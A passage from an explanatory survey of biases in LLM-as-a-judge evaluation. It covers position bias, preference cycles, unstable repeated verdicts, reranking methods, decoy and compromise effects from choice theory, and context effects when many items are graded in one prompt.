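The position that judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. Other prompts can produce a more consistent preference for one position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, found that they favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion.

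The summaries in pairs with flipped verdicts were hardly more alike than those in other pairs, so measuring similarity wouldn't show which verdicts to distrust. Zarei and colleagues think a judge falls back on position when it detects no clear difference in quality. Judges may use length in a similar way. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

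There are several ways to reduce position bias:

- **Randomise the order.** Over many prompts, neither system gets an advantage, but individual verdicts are as unreliable as before.
- **Judge both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.** This doubles the cost and discards any difference in how confident the two verdicts were.
- **Average the probabilities from both orders.** If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 65%, so A wins. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.
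- **Let the judge call the two equal, and have it consider each criterion before deciding.** In Zarei and colleagues' tests, this combination cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

The last result measures only consistency, so an evaluator should also check how often the judge still picks a winner and whether people agree with its picks.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but it can have its own position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared fixed and balanced orderings in judge prompts that scored answers against a rubric. The choice of ordering changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

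### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more complete. Each choice is defensible, but together they form a preference cycle and give no ranking.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) in AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4.0% of prompts produced a cycle when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% in every case. Picking the winner of each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

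Position bias explains many of these cycles. They were more common on prompts where the order of the answers had affected a verdict. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this happened on over 96% of prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than using one random order. Some cycles remained even where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders.

Zarei and colleagues found even fewer cycles. Among groups of three summaries in which all the verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. But for the judges that most strongly favored one position, fewer than 170 of the 800 groups met that condition.

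Averaging over all the prompts removed the cycles between chatbots, but their win rates still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under that model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Small discrepancies like this make the ranking depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

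Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every chatbot with every other and combines the results using the Bradley–Terry model, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single opponent. With both methods correcting for answer length, the tournament's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.863 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval's. Of the 190 pairs of chatbots, the tournament ordered 13 differently from the human ranking, and AlpacaEval 17.

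The improvement is modest for the number of matches required. In a round robin, adding a chatbot to a ranking of 20 takes about 19 matches, each covering every prompt. A tournament that pairs each newcomer with chatbots of similar strength needs about five matches and agreed with the human ranking almost as well. This kind of adaptive pairing can inflate reliability coefficients, so the agreement with human votes is better evidence that the method works.

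Allowing ties led to more position bias and more cycles in this study, but newer judges became more consistent when Zarei and colleagues combined ties with separate criteria. A tie option is therefore worth testing with the particular judge and prompt before relying on it.

### Verdicts that change when nothing else does

LLM judges can also change their verdicts when they see the same answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their question.

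The share of verdicts that went against the majority varied widely around the average from question to question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. If 14% of the verdicts on a question go against the majority, two randomly chosen runs will disagree even more often, 24% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from position bias, because the order of the answers varied at random between runs.

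Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces the effect of random changes in a judge's verdicts. In this study, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes weren't enough. Voting doesn't remove position bias if the order of the answers stays the same.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word, reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains because the computers running the model can introduce tiny differences in its calculations.

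*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this remaining variation by running four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On a set of 500 prompts, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once.

Scoring answers one at a time was no more stable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on another benchmark, the higher-scoring model in a pair changed from one run to the next in 5.4% of comparisons.

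These flips mostly averaged out in Gemini's overall ranking of ten models. Its top group was the same in all ten runs, whatever the size of the group. By contrast, the Sonnet judges' top three or top five changed in about half the comparisons between runs.

Even for Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically reliable, mainly because the benchmark had too few prompts. When ranking systems, it is therefore usually better to spend money on new prompts than on repeated runs. Repeated runs are more useful when each verdict matters, such as when choosing which answer a user will see.

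### From sliding windows to long lists

Early language models couldn't fit many documents into one prompt. RankGPT, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, got around this by ranking a long list in overlapping parts. To rank 100 search results, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model ranks the documents in places 81 to 100.
2. The window moves up ten places, and the model ranks places 71 to 90. These now include the ten best documents from the first step.
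3. This continues until the ninth call ranks places 1 to 20.

A relevant document that starts in 95th place can move to the top. But the process is slow, because each call can start only after the previous one finishes.

Qin and colleagues took the opposite approach the same year with pairwise ranking prompting, in which the model compares two documents at a time. This is easier for a weaker model, but 100 documents make 4,950 pairs. A sorting algorithm needs fewer comparisons because it skips those whose results follow from earlier ones, which works if the judge's preferences don't form cycles.

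Newer models can fit all 100 documents into one prompt, but ranking them in a single call can work less well than using a sliding window. In *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), single-call rankings of 100 documents had an nDCG@10 of 0.428, compared with 0.453 for a sliding window. Training can reverse this. *ResRank* (2026) describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which models trained to rank whole lists could beat sliding windows, while models without this training did clearly worse.

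Another option is to show the model all the documents but ask for only part of the ranking at a time. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the model repeatedly names the best and the worst document, filling in the ranking from both ends. A complete ranking took 50 choices, compared with 98 when the model named only the best or only the worst.

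*Deal With It* (Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues, 2026) presents DealRank, a method that deals 100 search results into five groups of 20. The first group gets results 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second gets 2, 7, 12 and so on. The model ranks all five groups at the same time, and the top four results from each go into a final ranking.

Dealing the results out across groups matters because a search engine already puts most of the relevant documents near the top. If the first group held results 1 to 20, it might contain eight of the ten best documents, and four of those eight would have to drop out.

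On the ten public test sets that Godfrey and colleagues used, DealRank with Gemini 3 Flash reached an nDCG@10 of 0.576, close to the sliding window's 0.579. Splitting the results into consecutive blocks gave 0.549. Averaged over six recent models, the scores of DealRank and the sliding window differed by less than 0.001. In a speed test with another model, DealRank took about 3 seconds per query and the sliding window about 11. For ranking documents, several short lists therefore still seem to work better than one very long list.

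This may not apply to chatbot answers, which are often longer than search results and harder to judge. It also matters less, because evaluators rarely need to rank 100 answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench answers by writing out their order directly, it put 86.8% of the pairs in the right order, about as many as when it compared the answers two at a time. When they asked it to write out every pairwise preference before the list, accuracy fell to 83.7%.

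Ranking six answers in one list takes one call, while comparing them in pairs takes 15, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. In one comparison of list methods, asking for the full ranking directly produced the most position bias, but the effect isn't always large. In 15,000 rankings of five answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. To reduce this bias, an evaluator could ask for three lists, shuffling the answers each time, and average the ranks. For six answers, that would take 3 calls instead of 30. Shuffling wouldn't help if the other answers in the list affect the result, and Tripathi and colleagues found that replacing a third answer sometimes reversed a judge's preference between the first two.

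## How the other options change a choice

The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a third answer shouldn't change the odds between the first two. If a judge chooses summary A twice as often as summary B when those are the only options, the judge should still choose A twice as often as B when C is added, however often C wins. The assumption follows from an axiom underlying psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice.

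A year later, the economist Gérard Debreu described a case where the axiom leads to an odd result. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit him with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model. In his example, the options are a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors. Suppose a listener likes all three options equally and picks each half the time when offered any two.

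| On offer | Quartet | Symphony, first conductor | Symphony, second conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet and one version of the symphony | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| All three, by Luce's axiom | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three, if the two versions share their appeal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last row is more plausible, because someone in the mood for Debussy has no reason to switch when a second version of the symphony is added. But the odds of choosing the quartet over the first version then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the axiom.

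Adding a third option can change the odds between the first two without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 judges prefer summary A to summary B, and 60 prefer B. If B's author enters a near-copy, the 40 still choose A, while the 60 split evenly between the two versions. A now has the most first places, with 40 against 30 and 30, although 60 judges still think B is better. Full rankings would show that preference, but counting only first places hides it.

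### Similar, inferior and extreme options

In other cases, the third option changes the preference itself. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three patterns, each named after what the new option C does to the choice between A and B:

| Effect | Option C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | resembles B and is about as good | A gains on B |
| Attraction | resembles B but is clearly worse | B gains on A |
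| Compromise | is more extreme than B, which becomes the middle option | B gains on A |

The psychologist Amos Tversky explained the similarity effect in 1972 with a theory called elimination by aspects, in which people consider one feature at a time and drop every option that lacks it. *Elimination by aspects*, an introductory article, gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then compares the rest by distance from the beach, then by guest reviews. The theory produces Debreu's numbers. Suppose a judge starts with accuracy half the time and with clarity the other half. If only A is accurate, and only B and its copy are clear, A wins half the time and the other two win a quarter of the time each.

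Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects both imply a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option can never increase the share of people who choose an existing one. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tried to produce violations of this rule. They asked 153 business students to choose among products in six categories, including cars, restaurants and beers, with each product described by two attributes. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a six-pack for $1.80 with a rating of 40. The decoy was clearly worse than the first beer, which cost the same, but not clearly worse than the second, which cost more.

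Only about 2% of choices went to a decoy, but decoys still increased the share of the product they resembled by an average of 9.2 percentage points, compared with students who saw no decoy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points. Huber and colleagues think many of them repeated their earlier answers.

One possible explanation is that a decoy widens the range of quality among the options. The 20-point gap in quality between the two beers covers the whole range when they are the only options, but only two-thirds of it once a beer rated 40 is added, so the gap may look smaller. Decoys that widened the range increased the target's share by 13 points. But more extreme ones, such as a beer rated 30, had no larger effect, so this can't be the whole explanation.

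*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) demonstrated the compromise effect with 372 marketing students. In one product category, calculators with more functions were also more likely to need repair. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of repair received 26% of the choices when it was the simplest of three, and 48% when it was in the middle. Across 11 such comparisons in five categories, being in the middle raised a product's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the gains were statistically significant.

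Moving a calculator to the middle of a set also changes the options it is compared with, which could explain part of the gain. In a test with batteries, Simonson avoided this by describing a third battery that wasn't available, so people always chose between the same two. The share who chose the shorter-lived one still rose from 40% to 66% when the unavailable battery made it the middle option.

Simonson also told some of the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for their reasons. This increased the attraction effect by about 17 points on average but the compromise effect by only 2.6 points. Evaluators often ask judges to explain their verdicts, and this result suggests that doing so could change how much a weak option affects the choice between the others.

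### When attraction disappears

The attraction effect may depend on options being described with numbers, so it may not apply to essays. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) looked for the effect in 38 studies. They found significant attraction in four of the five cases where numbers alone described the options, and in two of the five where numbers came with a picture or a verbal description. They never found it in the 27 cases where people could see, taste or otherwise directly experience at least one attribute.

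In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, sometimes with a 28% chance of winning $30 as a decoy. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share barely changed, from 34% to 35%. People rarely chose the decoy in either version, so they could evidently see that it was worse than the $33 gamble.

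A bad option can even harm the one it resembles. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the normal grape drink's share from 53% to 39%, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The decoy increased the target's share in only three of 19 studies with real or realistic products, by at most 5 percentage points. Some samples were small, so Frederick and colleagues could have missed a weak attraction effect in any one study, but the studies together show no sign of one.

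Lee (2014) reported that Simonson said the attraction effect still applied in the market at the time, with some caveats. Later experiments found that it appears, disappears or reverses depending on how the information is displayed. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2022) describes it as an effect that once seemed large and easy to replicate but whose scope is now in doubt.

How the options are displayed may therefore affect evaluators more than whether the set includes a decoy. A judge who reads three essays is more like someone tasting drinks than someone comparing prices and ratings. A manager who compares three chatbots in a table of accuracy and clarity scores is in the same position as the students choosing beers, so a chatbot that nobody would buy could influence the decision.

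### Adding labels to a decision model

Jev is a hosted model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested it in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, with hypotheses registered in advance. Jev had to label banking questions, requests to a digital assistant and news articles. For each text, they first offered only the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. They measured how the odds between the first two changed on 647 texts where both had been serious candidates.

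The third label was one of five kinds: a label from an unrelated subject, one picked at random from the same subject, one similar to the correct label, one similar to the wrong label, or a paraphrase of the wrong label. All five kinds shifted the odds by more than random variation between runs could explain. On the two main datasets, the natural log of the odds typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Even a news topic offered as a label for a banking question had an effect, although Jev gave it a probability of at most 0.1%.

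These shifts rarely changed the final answer. On the banking questions, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the same request. Accuracy stayed at about 85% to 86% with any one label added, so the odds between two labels were not clearly more correct when Jev was given only those two.

Jev showed a similarity effect for the wrong label. Adding a label that resembled it took probability from it and improved the odds of the correct label by about 10%. An attraction effect would have lowered those odds. But this was a weak test of attraction, because the added labels were similar to the wrong one without being clearly worse. Rajput and colleagues leave clearly worse decoys to future work.

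Adding a label similar to the correct one improved the odds of the correct label by about 10% when the added label came first in the list, but had no detectable effect when it came last. Attraction would predict the improvement, but these results are harder to interpret because even random labels tended to help the correct one slightly. The cause may be a general tendency to favour whichever label is already most likely to be chosen.

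Adding a paraphrase recreates Debreu's example. On the 547 texts used for this test, the average probabilities were as follows:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| After, by Luce's axiom | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| After, if the two wrong labels share their appeal | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| After, as observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

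The correct label lost almost none of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the wrong labels' combined share instead of half, so Jev didn't treat the two wordings as equivalent.

Longer lists of options distorted the odds more. When the researchers added labels from other subjects, the typical shift in log-odds grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 turns a probability of 70% into about 46% or 87%, depending on its direction. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding labels from the same subject did less harm.

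Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost entirely removed the dependence on the other options, but picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than Jev's ordinary choice. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for separate questions and 84.9% for a single choice. Ties explain little of the difference, because they occurred in only 3.9% of cases. Jev apparently needed all the labels in the same question to identify the best one.

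A second model, Kev-4B, scores each option independently, and the odds between two labels barely moved when the researchers added a third. A small general-purpose language model that read all the labels in its prompt showed typical shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 from a single added label. Independence of irrelevant alternatives makes Kev-4B's probabilities comparable across lists, but it doesn't make them accurate. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label cut the correct label's odds against the two wrong wordings combined by 43%, close to the halving that Luce's axiom predicts. Kev-4B also lost more accuracy than Jev as the list grew.

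Adding up to 128 other yes/no questions to the same request changed Jev's probability for the correct label by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. This reflects how Jev handles separate questions, and an LLM judge that grades many answers in one prompt may behave differently.

### Changing the third answer

Choosing a label for a banking question is a long way from judging the quality of a chatbot's answer. Tripathi and colleagues ran a test closer to that task, with two Llama 3 models as judges and answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot responses. Each judge saw answers A, B and C to a prompt, and then A, B and D. The researchers kept A and B in the same order and counted how often the preference between them reversed:

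| Judge | Changed answer listed last | Changed answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

When the judges considered only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were slightly lower, from 6.0% to 14.6%.

Some of these reversals may be random. The researchers don't report how often the judges reversed themselves on an identical set, and other LLM judges have changed up to about 10% of their verdicts between identical runs. But random variation wouldn't easily explain why both judges reversed more often when the changed answer came first. Similar labels also had a larger effect on Jev when they came first.

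The test doesn't show which effect occurred, because the researchers didn't choose C and D to resemble A or B, or to be worse than either. To test for attraction, an evaluator could add a damaged copy of B, for example with one paragraph missing, and check whether B then beats A more often. To test for the similarity effect, the evaluator would need to add an equally good paraphrase of B instead.

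### When the new option is better

Adding options can also change a result simply because the new options are good. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, using 307 dilemmas in which a person or an AI system had to choose between two actions. They then added a compromise, which kept part of what each side wanted, and a reframed option, which approached the problem differently. In total, 31 people took part in the two-option and four-option experiments, with five judging each dilemma. Fifteen language models judged the same dilemmas.

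With four options on offer, people and models often abandoned both original actions. The table shows how often they chose one of the two new options, depending on who had written them:

| | New options written by people | New options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People chose the new options about equally often whoever had written them, while the models chose those written by GPT-5 twice as often as the others. The models seem to prefer machine-written text, though some of the gap may come from the dilemmas, which differed between the two groups of options.

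The instructions also affected the result. The researchers had asked the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion suits a compromise. When they used a neutral prompt instead, the average share of the new options across 12 models fell from 58% to 49%.

The popularity of the compromises isn't evidence of Simonson's compromise effect. In Simonson's study, a calculator gained share because a different calculator appeared beside it. In Choi and colleagues' study, the compromise was itself the new option, and it may have won because it was the best one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives allows a new option to take any share, as long as the odds between the original two stay the same. Choi and colleagues report overall shares rather than those odds, and different people judged the two-option and four-option versions,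 so the results can't show whether anyone's preference between the original actions changed. They do show that the winner of a pair may be an action that most people would reject if they had a better one.

### What a ranking of one set measures

If the other items influence a judge, a ranking measures each item relative to the set it appeared in. Suppose judges who see only summaries A and B prefer A 55% of the time, and adding a third summary, C, shifts the log-odds by 0.3 against A, about as much as a similar label typically shifted them for Jev. Judges who rank all three will put A above B only 47.5% of the time, so B will rank higher more often than A.

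Collecting more rankings of the same three summaries won't remove C's effect on the order of A and B. After 1,000 rankings, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 44% to 51%, so the order is still uncertain. After 10,000, it runs from 46.5% to 48.5%, and the evaluator can be confident that B ranks above A when C is present. New judges won't help if C affects them the same way.

Rankings of this one set also can't reveal the problem. A Plackett–Luce model can fit them well, with narrow error bars, because they contain no information about how A and B would compare without C. The shift can be detected only if evaluators also judge A and B as a pair or alongside other summaries. If those other summaries vary at random, their effects partly average out, and each summary's estimated strength describes how it does in a typical set.

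Whether the shift is an error depends on how people will use the ranking. A search engine shows its results together, so a ranking that reflects how they look side by side may be appropriate. A chatbot user usually sees one answer, and doesn't benefit if that answer ranked first only because of the others in its set.

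## Grading many items in one prompt

Batch grading doesn't require a winner, so all the items could pass, or none. Evaluators therefore tend to treat the verdicts as if the judge had graded each item alone.

Batching saves money because an evaluator who puts 25 answers in one prompt pays for the grading instructions once instead of 25 times. Xie and Alanwar cite a study by Pipal and colleagues of social-science annotation, in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

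Steady accuracy doesn't mean that the verdicts stay the same. A language model writes from left to right, so in a batch of 25 texts (x₁ to x₂₅), the probability of its twelfth verdict, y₁₂, can depend on all the texts and on the earlier verdicts:

P(y₁₂ | x₁, …, x₂₅, y₁, …, y₁₁)

### Decisions that change with the batch

Xie and Alanwar measured the effect in five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated the harm in social-media comments, graded short science answers against a reference answer, and gave Yelp reviews one to five stars. For each task, the models graded 2,000 items one at a time and in batches of 25, with three different random assignments of items to batches. The researchers turned each grade into a yes/no decision, such as whether a comment was harmful enough to flag.

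Trivial changes to a prompt can also flip decisions. The researchers therefore kept the batches the same and renamed the item labels, reworded the instructions or ran the prompts one at a time. The table shows the range across the five models, using the change that flipped the most decisions for each model.

| Task | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Decisions changed by a trivial change |
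|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Science answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

Star ratings changed least because most reviews make the rating obvious, while the other two tasks contain many borderline cases. One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which the human grader marked correct. The model Qwen3-4B also marked the answer correct when grading it alone, with a probability of 97%. In three random batches, the model marked it only partly correct twice and correct once.

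These changes barely affected overall accuracy. The researchers measured it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. On the two ambiguous tasks, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Accuracy can stay the same because a new batch corrects some decisions and makes others wrong. For example, if two batches each produce 25% wrong decisions and 17.5% of the items are wrong in both, then 15% of the decisions differ even though the batches are equally accurate.

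*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found similar changes when models decided which studies belonged in five literature reviews. Moving from single studies to batches of 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of decisions by Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3% to 14.0% by GPT-5-mini. In one review, batching raised Llama's F2-score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 of the 114 changed decisions got worse. The model found 29 more relevant studies but dropped 13 others and added 72 irrelevant ones.

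Larger models are less sensitive to the batch but still affected by it. When Xie and Alanwar repeated the two ambiguous tasks with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 5.9% to 14.6% of their decisions. Confidence also gives little protection, since on those tasks the five smaller models changed 6% to 21% of the decisions they had been sure about when grading the item alone.

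### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

To find out how the other items in a batch influence a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote one, swapped in material from a different batch, and checked whether the decision changed. On the ambiguous tasks, swapping only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, swapping only the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%, and swapping both changed 9% to 22%.

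The two influences therefore overlap instead of adding up. Some of the changes may also come from the editing itself, because verdicts that don't match the texts beside them tend to make the model less certain. But the content of the earlier verdicts clearly matters, since lowering all of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions.

The first verdict in a batch, which has no earlier verdicts to depend on, was more stable than later ones. When the researchers kept an item in the same position and shuffled the items around it, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in first position and 9.9% to 11.8% for items further down.

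### Order, slot and membership

Putting an item in a new random batch changes three things: which items are its neighbours (membership), the order of those neighbours, and the item's own place in the list (its slot). Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by changing some of the three and keeping the others fixed. For example, shuffling a batch changes order and slot but not membership, so any extra effect of a completely new batch must come from membership.

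| Source | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 42–69% |
| Slot | 9–32% |
| Membership | 1–25% |
| Slot and membership in combination | about 7% on average |

The ranges cover the five models on the two ambiguous tasks. A later experiment, which graded each batch in nine orders, gave a more precise range of 11% to 22% for membership.

These are shares of variance in an underlying score, not shares of flipped decisions. Suppose the judge has a precise impression of each item and says yes when it exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary mostly because the items differ, and partly because their contexts do. If context contributes 1% of the variance, its standard deviation is a tenth of the total, because a standard deviation is the square root of a variance. That is enough to push many items near the threshold across it. When half of all items pass, the share of decisions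 that differ between two random contexts is

arccos(1 − D) / π

where D is the share of the variance that comes from context. A D of 1% flips 4.5% of decisions, and a D of 10% flips 14.4%. On the ambiguous tasks, Xie and Alanwar estimated D at 6% to 24%. AUROC falls roughly in proportion to D itself, so a context effect too small to show up in accuracy can still flip many decisions.

Voting is also inefficient, because the number of flips scales roughly with the square root of the variance. If an evaluator grades a batch in nine orders and averages each item's scores, the variance from order and slot falls by a factor of nine, but the number of flips falls only by a factor of about three. Taking the majority verdict on each item removes even fewer flips, because it counts a near miss the same as a clear no. By Xie and Alanwar's model, 42% to 45% of the flips would remain after such a vote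 even if an item's neighbours had no effect. But the neighbours are the same in all nine orders, so their influence doesn't average out, and in the experiment 52% to 60% of the flips between batches remained.

Drawing new neighbours for each vote solves that problem, but batched verdicts also differ systematically from single-item ones. On average, verdicts from one random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 16.0% of decisions, and the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed on 12.6%. Where the fifteen-batch majority and the single-item verdict differed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so these differences don't show that batches are less accurate.

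### Fewer acceptances after an acceptance

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) examines how earlier verdicts affect later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, accepting or rejecting every proposal in turn. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

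Part of this gap could come from the proposals themselves. Each batch contains every proposal once, so after a good one the remaining 29 are slightly worse on average. That could explain at most about 3.4 of the 6.4 points. To separate the two causes, Li and Ding fitted a model that gives each proposal its own strength:

P(accept) = logistic(θ + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + β₃y₃ + γf + u)

Here θ is the proposal's strength, and y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise. y₂ and y₃ encode the verdicts on the two proposals before that one in the same way. f is 1 only for the first proposal in the batch, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. For Gemini, the previous verdict alone was enough, so β₂ and β₃ drop out.

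The estimate of β₁ was negative for all three judges, at −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude. If a proposal had a 70% chance of acceptance after a run of rejections, its chance right after an acceptance would be 58% with Gemini and 45% with Claude. Claude was also unusually generous to the first proposal. In a simplified version of its fitted model, the first of six equally good proposals has a 91% chance of acceptance and the second has a 42% chance. GPT-5.4-mini's leniency varied the most from batch to batch. A proposal with a 50% chance in a typical batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient.

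Li and Ding checked the fitted models on 100 new batches per judge by predicting how often each combination of two verdicts would occur one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The study couldn't have detected an effect of which proposals were in the batch, because every batch contained the same 30 proposals and the model has no term for the neighbours' texts.

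### The best item and the better group

A common remedy for order effects is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. In Li and Ding's model, this identifies the best item. Every proposal appears in nearly the same mix of contexts, and a stronger proposal is more likely to be accepted in any context, so its average acceptance rate will be higher. The proof requires a gap between the top two proposals, but for Gemini with 30 proposals, a gap of about 2.3 percentage points is enough. With small sets, balancing the orders instead of shuffling them can also help slightly.

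Comparing two groups by their average acceptance rates is riskier, because equal differences in strength don't produce equal differences in acceptance. Suppose group A has two proposals with strengths of 0 and 4, and group B has two with a strength of 2, so both groups average 2. Without context effects, the judge accepts A's proposals 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%, and each of B's 88% of the time. B looks better by 14 points only because its proposals are more alike. When most proposals have less than a 50% chance of being accepted, the more varied group looks better instead.

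More shuffling doesn't remove this bias. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average strength, one much more varied than the other. Simple averaging put the varied group ahead in 83% of runs with 30 batches and 98% with 150. The difference was statistically significant in 18% of runs with 30 batches and 55% with 150, when the rate should have been 5%. A standard test based on the fitted model kept this rate between 3.8% and 5.5%, but the test had an advantage because the simulated judges followed the same model.

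The simple averages, 74% and 88%, correctly measure the share of each system's outputs that the judge would accept. They mislead only as estimates of average strength, where an outstanding proposal can make up for a weak one. Averaging acceptance rates has the same effect when a judge sees each item alone, so the problem isn't specific to batches.

Li and Ding also compared an older and a newer statistical method for finding related terms in research papers. The three judges decided whether 30 pairs of terms, 15 found only by the older method and 15 only by the newer one, were meaningfully related. An earlier human assessment had favoured the newer method. With GPT-5.4-mini, averaging and the fitted model both favoured it too. With Claude, averaging showed no clear difference, while the fitted model favoured the newer method. With Gemini, averaging significantly favoured the older method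 and the fitted model was inconclusive. Gemini had accepted 86% of the pairs and given the same verdict on 60% of them in every batch, so its verdicts provided little information about which method was better.

However, the human assessment is a weak standard because it comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the newer method, and Li is an author of both papers.

### Several criteria in one call

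Evaluators can also batch criteria by asking a judge to check one answer against a whole rubric at once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a separate call for each criterion, using Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge answers to medical and scientific questions. Checking all the criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and made repeated verdicts less consistent in seven of eight. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models rather than with people.

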